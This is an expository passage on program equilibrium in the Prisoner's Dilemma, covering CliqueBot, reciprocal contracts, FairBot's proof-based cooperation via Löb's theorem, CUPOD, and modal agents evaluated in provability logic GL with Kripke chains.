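Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Each receives a text identical to its own and cooperates, so each player earns 2. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate too.

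Several people found this program independently. Barasz and colleagues credit Preston McAfee's *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984) and Howard's 1988 article with algorithms that always return an answer, cooperate with themselves and never cooperate with a defector. In Howard's setting, each program receives its opponent's Gödel number but not its own, so it is not obvious that a self-recognizing program exists. Nakayama recounts in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that Howard built one explicitly, in English and in a programming language. Ariel Rubinstein described such programs in words in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and discussed how they might help economists model players with limited reasoning powers. Nakayama derived the existence of such programs from the recursion theorem.

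In 2004, Tennenholtz contributed the general concept of program equilibrium and a folk theorem about the payoffs it permits. He proved that a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least as much as the others could limit that player to. In his proof, all players submit the same text, which assigns each player a part and punishes anyone whose text is different.

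In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, each player can be held down to 0. The theorem therefore covers both mutual cooperation and lopsided arrangements. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, Row earns 0.5 on average and Column earns 2.5. Both payoffs are above 0, so some pair of programs sustains this arrangement as an equilibrium. Players who can read each other's programs can cooperate, but they still need some other way to choose which equilibrium to aim for.

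### The same behaviour in a different text

CliqueBot's equilibrium depends on both players submitting exactly the same text. If one player adds a comment, a remark for human readers that the computer ignores, the result depends on where the comment goes.

If the author adds a comment to both the template and the program built from it, the new program is a CliqueBot that recognizes the text with the comment. Its text differs from the original's, so the two programs defect against each other and both players earn 0.

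The result is worse if a player adds the comment only at the end of the finished program. The stored template still produces the original text, so the new program cooperates with the original CliqueBot. The original compares the full texts, finds the comment and defects. The player who submitted the commented program earns −1 and the other player earns 3. The two programs return the same action against every opponent, yet one exploits the other. Nakayama calls this kind of program self-sacrificing because it cooperates with the original but defects against its own copies.

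A change of encoding also breaks cooperation. Barasz and colleagues note that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if they used different Gödel numberings. CliqueBot responds only to how its opponent is written, not to what the opponent does, which is also why the modal logic used later for other programs cannot describe it.

An obvious fix is to ignore irrelevant differences between programs. Nakayama starts with a finite set of redundant instructions and counts two programs as kin if both can be obtained from a common ancestor by adding such instructions at the end. A computer can decide whether two programs are kin because an ancestor's code number is never larger than that of its descendants, so there are only finitely many candidates to check. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. The added instructions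 don't change what the program does, so its kin cooperate with it in return. The clique now has infinitely many members, but two programs with different ancestors still defect against each other.

Comparing texts cannot extend the clique to every program with the same behaviour, because no algorithm can recognize identical behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, the same limit applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, if some programs have the property and others don't. Nakayama applies this to his own construction and shows that no program can identify all the kinship-recognizing programs, even if they all define kinship the same way. A program can still recognize many suitable opponents and defect when it cannot tell whether an opponent is suitable.

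Another repair is to give the program a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues object that this assumes a predefined circle of cooperators and leaves all the relevant reasoning outside the program. The programmer may list a text only if that program would cooperate with the finished program, list included, so the programmer has to determine what the program was supposed to determine about its opponents. The finished list does not cover programs written later, or a listed program to which someone has since added a comment. A longer list makes such failures rarer, but any finite list leaves out infinitely many programs that would have cooperated.

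Lists also bring back the circularity. If P's list contains Q's text and Q's list contains P's text, each text has to contain the other, which is impossible if the authors simply copy them in. The quine trick can be extended to build both texts at once, but then the two authors have to plan them together.

### Contracts that refer to each other

Economists met the same difficulty in contracts. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) analyses games in which each player's contract makes their action depend on the other players' contracts. A 2009 version illustrates the problem with tax treaties. Pennsylvania exempts workers who live in another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. An unconditional exemption by the other state should not count as reciprocal, because Pennsylvania would then have no reason to give anything in return. A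 reciprocal law has to be one that exempts residents of states with a reciprocal law, so the definition contains the term it defines.

If contracts depend on actions instead, they can fail in the ways described in the previous section. If two firms each promise to match the other's high price and otherwise to sell at cost, two different outcomes fit their contracts. If each firm promises to charge strictly less than the other, no outcome fits both contracts.

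Peters and Szentes avoid this by requiring every contract to be a function, definable in a formal language, from the Gödel codes of the other players' contracts to an action. Every contract has a code, so every combination of contracts determines what each player does. (A definable function need not be computable, so some of these contracts could not be carried out by any program.)

One might try to write a reciprocal contract as "cooperate if the other contract's code is n", and choose n to be the code of this very contract. In general no such number exists, because changing n also changes the contract's code. Peters and Szentes therefore begin with a template that has a gap x:

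cₓ(n) = C if n is the code of the text obtained by putting x into the gap of text number x, and D otherwise.

Let k be the code of this template. Putting k into the gap gives a contract that cooperates if the other contract's code is that of the text obtained by putting k into the gap in the text whose code is k. That text is the contract itself, so if both players sign it, both cooperate. If only one player signs it, the codes differ and that player defects. This is CliqueBot written as a contract, and it uses the construction from the diagonal lemma.

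The contract also puts into finite form a condition that would otherwise be endless: exempt any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on. In Nigel Howard's hierarchy of metagames, a rule could respond only to rules from a lower level. A contract responds to another contract's number, and every contract, however complex, has a number, so two copies of the same contract can respond to each other.

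Peters and Szentes also allow for players who should take different actions. For example, one state might grant a full exemption and the other a partial one, so each law has to refer to the other instead of to itself. When every player knows all the relevant facts, they prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's. When players have private information, such contracts can in general achieve less than a central designer who sets the rules for everyone.

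The nested rule depends on the opponent's behaviour, but CliqueBot and the reciprocal contract check only the opponent's text. A program that has its own text can state the question about behaviour exactly. It can write down the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me", with both programs' texts filled in, and compute the sentence's Gödel number. Stating the sentence doesn't establish whether it is true, so a program called FairBot searches for a proof of it.

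## Asking for a proof that the opponent cooperates

FairBot replaces the matching rule, A ↔ B, with

A ↔ □B.

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The matching program M ran its opponent to determine whether it cooperated, so two copies of M ran each other forever. FairBot instead searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates. It can go through formal proofs one at a time, and checking whether each one proves this statement requires only the opponent's text. Two FairBots can therefore search at the same time without either waiting for the other's result.

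### FairBot's program

In the notation used for the quine, FairBot's template is

```
t = #; me = fill(t, t);
goal = the sentence "program opponent returns C on input me";
if PA has a proof of goal then return C else return D
```

The first two lines rebuild FairBot's text and write out the sentence about the opponent, and the third looks for a proof of it.

The third line can require an endless search. A program can list all proofs in order of length and stop when it finds the right one, but if no such proof exists, it never reaches "else". LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence. A real program has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts the main theorem to programs with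 limited memory and speed. The argument is easier to follow without a limit on proof length.

Barasz and colleagues also describe each player as a formula of arithmetic with a gap for the opponent's Gödel number. The player cooperates if filling the gap gives a true sentence. FairBot is then a formula FB(n) with this meaning:

"Putting ⌜FB⌝ into the gap of formula number n gives a sentence that PA proves."

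The construction behind the diagonal lemma lets FairBot's definition refer to FairBot's own Gödel number. Let β(m, n) be a formula with two gaps that expresses the following: if you put m into the first gap of formula number m, then put the Gödel number of the result into the gap of formula number n, the resulting sentence has a proof in PA. Let k be the Gödel number of β(m, n), and let FB(n) be β(k, n). Putting k into the first gap of formula number k gives β(k, n), which is FB(n) itself. So FB(n) means that PA proves the sentence obtained by putting FB's own Gödel number into formula number n, and PA can verify that A ↔ □B holds for every opponent.

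### Why the search seems bound to fail

Against the simplest opponents, FairBot does what the matching rule requires: it cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation PA can prove, and defects against DefectBot.

The difficult case is FairBot playing against another FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports on talks in which about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members predicted how the length-limited version, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), plays against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the proof search to fail and the program to defect. They usually reasoned that a proof that the second program cooperates would have to show that it finds a proof that the first cooperates, which would have to show that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on without end, whereas a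 formal proof must be finite.

The prediction is wrong because a proof does not have to spell out this regress. It can use a finite sentence that refers to its own provability, as the proof of Löb's theorem does. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.

### What PA can prove about provability

The theorem depends on three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences φ and χ:

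1. **Necessitation.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ, because PA can check the proof of φ.
2. **Distribution.** PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). If we write a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ one after the other, a single further line gives χ.
3. **Internal necessitation.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can itself carry out the argument for necessitation, so it proves that whatever has a proof provably has one.

Necessitation starts from a proof that actually exists, whereas internal necessitation is a conditional that PA proves even about sentences that have no proof.

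There is no fourth condition □φ → φ, since PA cannot in general go from □φ to φ. Löb's theorem states the limit exactly:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "If PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" only if it can prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself, even though this conditional looks like a harmless expression of trust in PA.

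Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as Levine notes. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of PA.

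| Line | Theorem | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma | ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Line 1 | Only one direction of the equivalence is needed at first. |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, line 2 | PA has just proved line 2 and can verify that it has. |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, line 3 | If ψ has a proof, so does "if ψ has a proof, then φ". |
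| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution | If that conditional has a proof, and its first part does too, then φ has a proof. |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 | If ψ has a proof, then φ has one as long as "ψ has a proof" has one. |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal necessitation | If ψ has a proof, then "ψ has a proof" does have one. |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 | If ψ has a proof, so does φ. |
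| 9 | □φ → φ | Assumption | If φ has a proof, φ is true. |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | Lines 8 and 9 | If ψ has a proof, φ is true. |
| 11 | ψ | Lines 1 and 10 | Line 10 is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ. |
| 12 | □ψ | Necessitation, line 11 | PA can verify that it has proved ψ. |
| 13 | φ | Lines 10 and 12 | ψ has a proof, so φ is true. |

The sentence ψ is the one from Curry's paradox with "is true" replaced by "has a proof", which removes the paradox. Without the assumption in line 9, the argument shows only that a proof of ψ would lead to a proof of φ (line 8). It proves φ itself only for sentences that satisfy □φ → φ, and FairBot's program provides such a sentence.

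### FairBot against FairBot

When FairBot plays against an exact copy, A and B are the same sentence, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is defined to cooperate if A has a proof, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call it a tidy logical accident that the two programs are identical here, and they give a second proof that does not use this fact. Suppose that two authors write FairBots in different programming languages. The first program cooperates if PA proves B, and the second cooperates if PA proves A. PA can verify both facts from the programs' texts, and the proof then takes five lines:

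1. (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B). Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate contains everything needed for a proof about each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "both programs cooperate" as φ.

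Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot is unaffected if someone adds a comment to one program or translates it into another language, as long as PA can still prove line 1 from the texts. The programmers do not need to agree on a text or know of each other's programs.

The proof uses only half of FairBot's definition, that it cooperates *if* it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CooperateBot also satisfies this half, since it always cooperates. The other half, that FairBot cooperates *only if* it finds such a proof, protects it from defectors.

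*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that most of the proof of Löb's theorem does not depend on how the programs choose their actions. Their policies enter only at line 9. In this application, ψ means "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate", which is hard to relate to anything either program does. The paper therefore conjectures that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole. It would begin by stating that it is a proof of mutual cooperation, infer that mutual cooperation has a proof, and conclude from the programs' policies that they cooperate.

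The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which two institutions sign an affidavit of this kind. Each already has a policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will, and representatives of each have inspected the other's rules, culture and staff. The affidavit states that both will cooperate. Each side can conclude from the affidavit and the inspection records that the other will cooperate. Both then cooperate under their policies, which makes the statement true. The affidavit does not enforce anything, so it would fail if either institution lacked the policy.

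Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft that LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Sections of the draft appeared online as *Loebian cooperation version 2*, where the program searches for a proof that both programs return the same action. The search condition is the inner condition of the nested rule, "the opponent cooperates if and only if I cooperate", with a box in front of it. Slepnev describes a set of programs that may differ in their details, and argues that any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium. His argument relies on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which he states without proof in these sections.

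In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write out the length-limited theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They report that A. M. Berns had already done the same for the programs of Barasz and colleagues, without length limits.

### Why two FairBots do not defect

Mutual defection seems to fit FairBot's definition just as well as mutual cooperation. If both programs defect, then A and B are false. A sound theory has no proofs of false sentences, so □A and □B are also false. Each program then defects because there is no proof that the other cooperates, so A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A both hold.

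PA's axioms and the programs' texts determine whether proofs of A and B exist, but this argument treats □A and □B as if we could set them to true or false to suit the outcome. Löb's theorem shows that both proofs exist, so □A and □B are true and mutual defection is impossible. The matching rule includes no such fact, so it cannot exclude mutual defection.

Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference to FairBot's "positive criterion for action". It needs a proof to cooperate and defects if it finds none. To prove mutual defection by the same method, we would need PA to prove that if both programs provably defect, then they do defect:

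□(¬A ∧ ¬B) → (¬A ∧ ¬B).

But a proof that the opponent defects has no direct effect on FairBot, which searches for a proof that the opponent *cooperates* and defects only if there is none. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that the opponent defects and that the opponent cooperates. Ruling this out requires PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects whenever there is a proof that the opponent defects, as the argument requires.

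Because FairBot's cooperation depends on a proof, it also has one definite outcome against each of the four opponents we used earlier to compare the matching and nested rules. In the last two rows, we assume that PA can prove that the opponent always does the same as FairBot, or always the opposite.

| Opponent | What FairBot's rule becomes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | □B is true | Both cooperate |
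| DefectBot | □B is false | Both defect |
| Does the same as FairBot | A ↔ □A | Both cooperate |
| Does the opposite of FairBot | B ↔ ¬□B | FairBot defects, the opponent cooperates |

The third row contains a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin had asked whether such a sentence has a proof, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does. The matching rule allowed either outcome here, but Löb's theorem implies cooperation.

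In the fourth row, where the matching rule had no solution, B is equivalent to "B has no proof", like Gödel's sentence. If PA proved B, it would also prove □B by necessitation, which contradicts B. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of B. FairBot therefore defects, and the opponent does the opposite and cooperates. FairBot earns 3 because its opponent's cooperation is true but unprovable.

This example also shows that FairBot's defection does not mean that the opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find a proof of a sentence as a proof that the sentence is false. FairBot defects both against an opponent that provably defects and against one that cooperates but whose cooperation PA cannot prove.

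### A player's view of the argument

Even someone who accepts every line of Löb's proof may find it hard to imagine a player deciding to cooperate on the strength of it. A revised definition of fairness, based on a suggestion by James Payor, makes the reasoning easier to follow. A player *betrays* the other by defecting even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A player is fair in the revised sense if it cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent does not betray it. For the first player, this is

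A ↔ □(□A → B),

and the second player's rule exchanges A and B.

Suppose that PA proves that the first player cooperates. Then the first player cannot betray the second, because that would require the first player to defect. PA can prove this too, so the second player's condition holds and it cooperates. This shows that the second player never betrays the first. PA can also prove that, since the argument uses only the two players' rules and the derivability conditions. The first player's condition therefore holds, so it cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does the second.

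This proof does not require the sentence ψ or Löb's theorem. The first player's reasoning amounts to "my opponent is fair, fair players don't betray anyone, so I can cooperate". Löb's theorem is still needed to show that the revised rule gives the same actions as FairBot's original rule.

### When proof of defection is the trigger

Löb's theorem itself does not favour cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* shows this with CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Without a length limit, its rule is

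¬A ↔ □¬B.

CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When two CUPODs meet, PA can verify □¬B → ¬A and □¬A → ¬B. These are the two conditionals from the FairBot proof with defection in place of cooperation, so the same five lines prove ¬A ∧ ¬B in PA. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other defects, and both defect and earn 0. The paper proves this for length-limited CUPODs whenever the limit is large enough.

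Duclaux and colleagues make the symmetry exact by choosing a formal system that treats the symbols for the two actions alike, so exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them throughout DUPOC's program, including in the sentence it tries to prove, gives CUPOD. Making this exchange in both of two programs reverses their actions against each other. Since two DUPOCs cooperate when their limits are large enough, two CUPODs with the same limits defect. This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, because neither program refers to them.

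DUPOC achieves mutual cooperation with its own copy more easily than CUPOD does with its own. Many readers expected the reverse because CUPOD looks more generous. It defects only after finding a proof that its opponent defects, so it never defects against a cooperator. CUPOD can also be exploited by an opponent that provably does the opposite of whatever CUPOD does. Its rule then becomes A ↔ ¬□A, and by the same reasoning as for FairBot's fourth opponent, A is true but has no proof. CUPOD therefore cooperates, its opponent defects, and CUPOD earns −1.

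On this basis, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* warns that two institutions may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they open their inner workings to each other, each may become able to predict the other's defection and defect in response. The paper suggests that institutions adopt a DUPOC-like policy before they become transparent.

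### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some program Y. By FairBot's definition, PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot, so Y does cooperate. FairBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. By the earlier argument about unexploitable programs that cooperate with their copies, two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

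The usual reason to believe PA is sound is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth. Duclaux and colleagues argue the same way, from outside their own system, to prove that it is sound. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

Levine observes that FairBot can rely on PA as long as PA proves no falsehoods about what the programs in question do, even if it is wrong about other things. If the opponent's program always stops, it is enough for PA to be consistent. Suppose such a program defects against FairBot. Its run is a finite calculation, so PA can reproduce it and prove that the program defects. If PA also proved that the program cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.

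If the opponent can consult an oracle, FairBot may cooperate with a defector even when the theory it searches for proofs in is consistent. PA+¬Con(PA) is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but PA cannot refute it, so PA+¬Con(PA) is also consistent. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction will then always defect, yet PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates. A FairBot that searched for proofs in this theory would find that proof, cooperate and earn −1.

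PA cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable, because such a proof would show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which, as explained earlier, PA cannot prove. We can trust FairBot only if we trust PA, and PA cannot prove that this trust is justified.

### FairBots that use different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if the first searches for proofs in one formal theory, T₁, and the second in another, T₂. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition: Löb's theorem applies to some theory S, T₁ and T₂ both prove everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do.

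To see why this is enough, write □ for provability in S and A ∧ B for the statement that both programs cooperate. If S proves A ∧ B, then T₁ proves that the second program cooperates, so the first finds a proof and cooperates. Likewise, T₂ proves that the first cooperates, so the second cooperates. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. This proof has counterparts in T₁ and T₂, where the two programs find them.

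The two theories may contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues pair a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) with one that uses PA+1. The first theory has the axiom that PA is inconsistent and the second that PA is consistent, but both contain PA, which can serve as S. The two programs cooperate because the proof they need uses neither of the conflicting axioms. Sharing PA is enough for this cooperation, but it does not prevent other opponents from exploiting the FairBot with the false axiom.

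## Computing what two such programs do

So far, each match between FairBot and an opponent has needed its own argument. Provability logic, known as GL after Gödel and Löb, replaces these arguments with a single calculation. The calculation works for any two programs whose actions depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' actions, and it always gives exactly one outcome.

### The rules of GL

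GL's formulas contain variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ ("true") and ⊥ ("false"), the usual logical connectives and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and every formula of these two forms:

□(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) (distribution)

□(□φ → φ) → □φ (Löb's axiom)

GL has two rules. Modus ponens derives χ from φ and φ → χ, and necessitation derives □φ from φ.

Internal necessitation, □φ → □□φ, is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let q stand for φ ∧ □φ. If φ holds, then so does □q → q, since □q implies □φ. So □φ implies □(□q → q), which implies □q by Löb's axiom. Since q includes □φ, □q implies □□φ.

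We can replace the variables with sentences of arithmetic. Arithmetic soundness is the theorem that every formula GL proves then becomes a theorem of PA, whichever sentences we choose. We can therefore write A and B for the two programs' actions, take from the programs' texts only the equations about A and B that PA can prove, and do the rest in GL. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if GL does not prove a formula, some choice of sentences turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove.

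A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no computer can do for PA. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to these games, notes that the tradeoff is less expressive power, because GL has no quantifiers. GL can express "the opponent defects against DefectBot", for example, but not "the opponent is unexploitable", which is a claim about every program the opponent might meet.

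### When a circular equation has one solution

A formula is modalized in p if every p in it lies inside a □. This condition distinguishes harmless circular equations from problematic ones.

| Equation | Is every p on the right inside a □? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ p | No | Every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬p | No | None |
| p ↔ □p | Yes | ⊤, which is true |
| p ↔ □¬p | Yes | □⊥, which is false |

The matching rule failed on the first two equations, which arise when the opponent does the same as the player or the opposite. The third is the equation for FairBot against its own copy. The fourth describes a sentence that is equivalent to the provability of its own negation. Its solution, □⊥, means that PA is inconsistent. For □⊥ to be a solution, PA must prove the statement "PA is inconsistent if and only if PA proves its own consistency", which is a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

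Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result in the 1970s. If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ that does not contain p and satisfies

GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

Any other variables in φ may appear in ψ. The solution is also unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if PA proves both s ↔ φ(s) and s′ ↔ φ(s′), then PA proves s ↔ s′.

The uniqueness result applies only to sentences that PA *proves* satisfy the equation, not to every sentence that gives the two sides the same truth value. For example, 0 = 1 is not a second solution of p ↔ □p, even though 0 = 1 is false and □(0 = 1) is also false because PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that the two are equivalent, because it would then prove its own consistency. The earlier argument that two FairBots might both defect fails because it relies on matching truth values alone.

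When the right-hand side is a single boxed statement, replacing p inside the box with ⊤ gives the solution. The equation p ↔ □p gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, and p ↔ □¬p gives □¬⊤, or □⊥. Formulas that combine several boxed statements take more steps.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to define a class of programs called modal agents. The simplest of them have a formula φ(p) in which every p is inside a □, and PA proves, for every opponent Z, that

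X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C).

The program's action thus depends only on what is provable about the opponent's action against it. Four of the programs described earlier work this way.

| Program | Formula φ(p) |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | ⊥ |
| FairBot | □p |
| CUPOD | ¬□¬p |

The formulas for CooperateBot and DefectBot contain no variable, so they meet the condition. The matching rule would have the formula p, which does not meet it.

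A modal agent's action may also depend on how its opponent acts against other programs. PrudentBot, for instance, looks for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues require these other programs to be modal agents too, and they assign each agent a rank to keep the definition from being circular. An agent of rank 0 refers only to the opponent's action against that agent. An agent of rank k may also refer to the opponent's actions against modal agents of lower rank, so FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1.

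The ranks also ensure that the calculation of a match ends. Suppose each program in an endless series X₀, X₁, X₂, … cooperates if and only if its opponent provably cooperates with the next program in the series. What X₀ does against itself would then depend on what X₀ does against X₁, which depends on what X₁ does against itself, which depends on what X₁ does against X₂, and so on. With ranks, every chain of references reaches rank 0 after finitely many steps.

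Using only rank-0 agents would avoid this machinery but rule out some strategies. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose that the agent X has the formula φ(p), and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that this fact has a proof, and so that FairBot cooperates with X. PA therefore proves that the opponent cooperates in both matches, so X's formula gives φ(⊤) in both and X takes the same action. To cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, as Binmore would require, a modal agent has to base its action on how its opponent treats some third program.

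### Rules that mention their own output

The definition of a modal agent does not let a program refer to its own action, but Barasz and colleagues show that allowing this would make no difference. Suppose that a program's rule is

A ↔ φ(A, B),

where every A and every B in φ lies inside a □. Then the program is also a modal agent in the original sense: there is a formula ψ, with every B inside a □, such that PA proves A ↔ ψ(B) for every opponent.

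The proof applies the fixed-point theorem twice, first for existence and then for uniqueness. By existence, there is a formula ψ(B) that satisfies ψ(B) ↔ φ(ψ(B), B). The program's action A satisfies the same equation, so by uniqueness PA proves that A is equivalent to ψ(B). The result extends to rules that refer to what lower-ranked programs do against the opponent, because each of those programs has a formula we can substitute.

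Take a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that both players cooperate:

A ↔ □(A ∧ B).

The right-hand side is a single boxed statement, so we can replace the A inside it with ⊤. This gives □(⊤ ∧ B), which simplifies to □B, FairBot's rule. To check, we substitute □B for A in the original equation and get □B ↔ □(□B ∧ B), which is true because □B implies □□B. The revised definition of fairness based on James Payor's suggestion, A ↔ □(□A → B), reduces to □B in the same way.

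The theorem formally resolves the circularity in conditional cooperation. A rule may refer to its own output as long as it refers only to what PA can prove about that output. An equivalent rule then exists that refers only to the opponent, and a programmer can implement that rule. The theorem does not apply to the plain nested rule, A ↔ (B ↔ A), in which neither action is inside a □, but it does apply to A ↔ □(B ↔ A).

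### Evaluating a match on a chain of worlds

To calculate a match between two rank-0 agents, we write down one equation for each program:

A ↔ φ(B) and B ↔ χ(A).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A ↔ φ(χ(A)), where every A on the right is still inside a □. This equation therefore has a unique solution that contains no variables, and Barasz and colleagues prove that this solution describes the first program's action. If the programs have higher ranks, we first work out the matches with the lower-ranked programs that they refer to.

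The easiest way to find the truth value of the solution is with Kripke models, which the logician Saul Kripke popularized for modal logic. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares them to truth tables. In ordinary logic, each row of a truth table is a possible situation in which every formula is either true or false. In a Kripke model, the situations are called worlds, and a relation between them determines which other worlds matter for a boxed statement. A single chain of worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, is enough here, though formulas that still contain variables may need a branching arrangement. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower-numbered worlds.

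World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. It represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. World 1 represents the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, none of these cases holds, but the values high up in the chain match the actual truth values.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the equations for the programs' actions.
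2. At world 0, make every boxed statement true and work out the actions.
3. At each following world, keep □φ true only if both □φ and φ were true at the world before, and work out the actions again.
4. Stop when the boxed statements have the same values at two worlds in a row. The programs take the actions at those worlds.

Each action depends only on boxed statements, whose values depend only on lower worlds, so every value required at a given step has already been computed. But with p ↔ p, the value at each world would depend on itself.

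The procedure always stops. Once a boxed statement is false at some world, it is false at all higher worlds, so its truth value can change at most once. The truth values of the boxed statements at one world determine the actions there, and therefore the truth values at the next world. If these values are the same at two successive worlds, they stay the same at all later worlds. A match with N different boxed statements therefore settles by world N.

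The equations for two FairBots are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

| World | □A | □B | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | true | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The values repeat immediately, so both programs cooperate. On the chain, the regress ends at world 0, where both boxed statements are true, although most of the computer scientists who predicted the outcome of this match expected it to be endless. Löb's theorem amounts to induction here. If a statement is true at a world whenever it is true at all lower worlds, then it is true at world 0, so also at world 1, and so on.

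Against DefectBot, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ ⊥.

| World | □B | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1 | false | Defects | Defects |
| 2 | false | Defects | Defects |

FairBot cooperates only at world 0, so its action is equivalent to □⊥, and in reality it defects. The table also shows which theory can prove this. For a match between modal agents, PA proves a statement about the outcome exactly when the statement is true at every world, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true at every world from n upwards. "FairBot defects" is false at world 0 and true from world 1 upwards, so PA+1 proves it but PA does not. World 0 is easy to overlook. In a later comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author admits being surprised that even this match requires an assumption of consistency.

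CooperateBot's equation is B ↔ ⊤.

| World | □B | FairBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Both cooperate at every world, so PA proves this outcome.

The method also settles a match whose outcome is hard to guess, FairBot against CUPOD. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A.

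| World | □B | □¬A | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1 | false | false | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | false | false | Defects | Cooperates |

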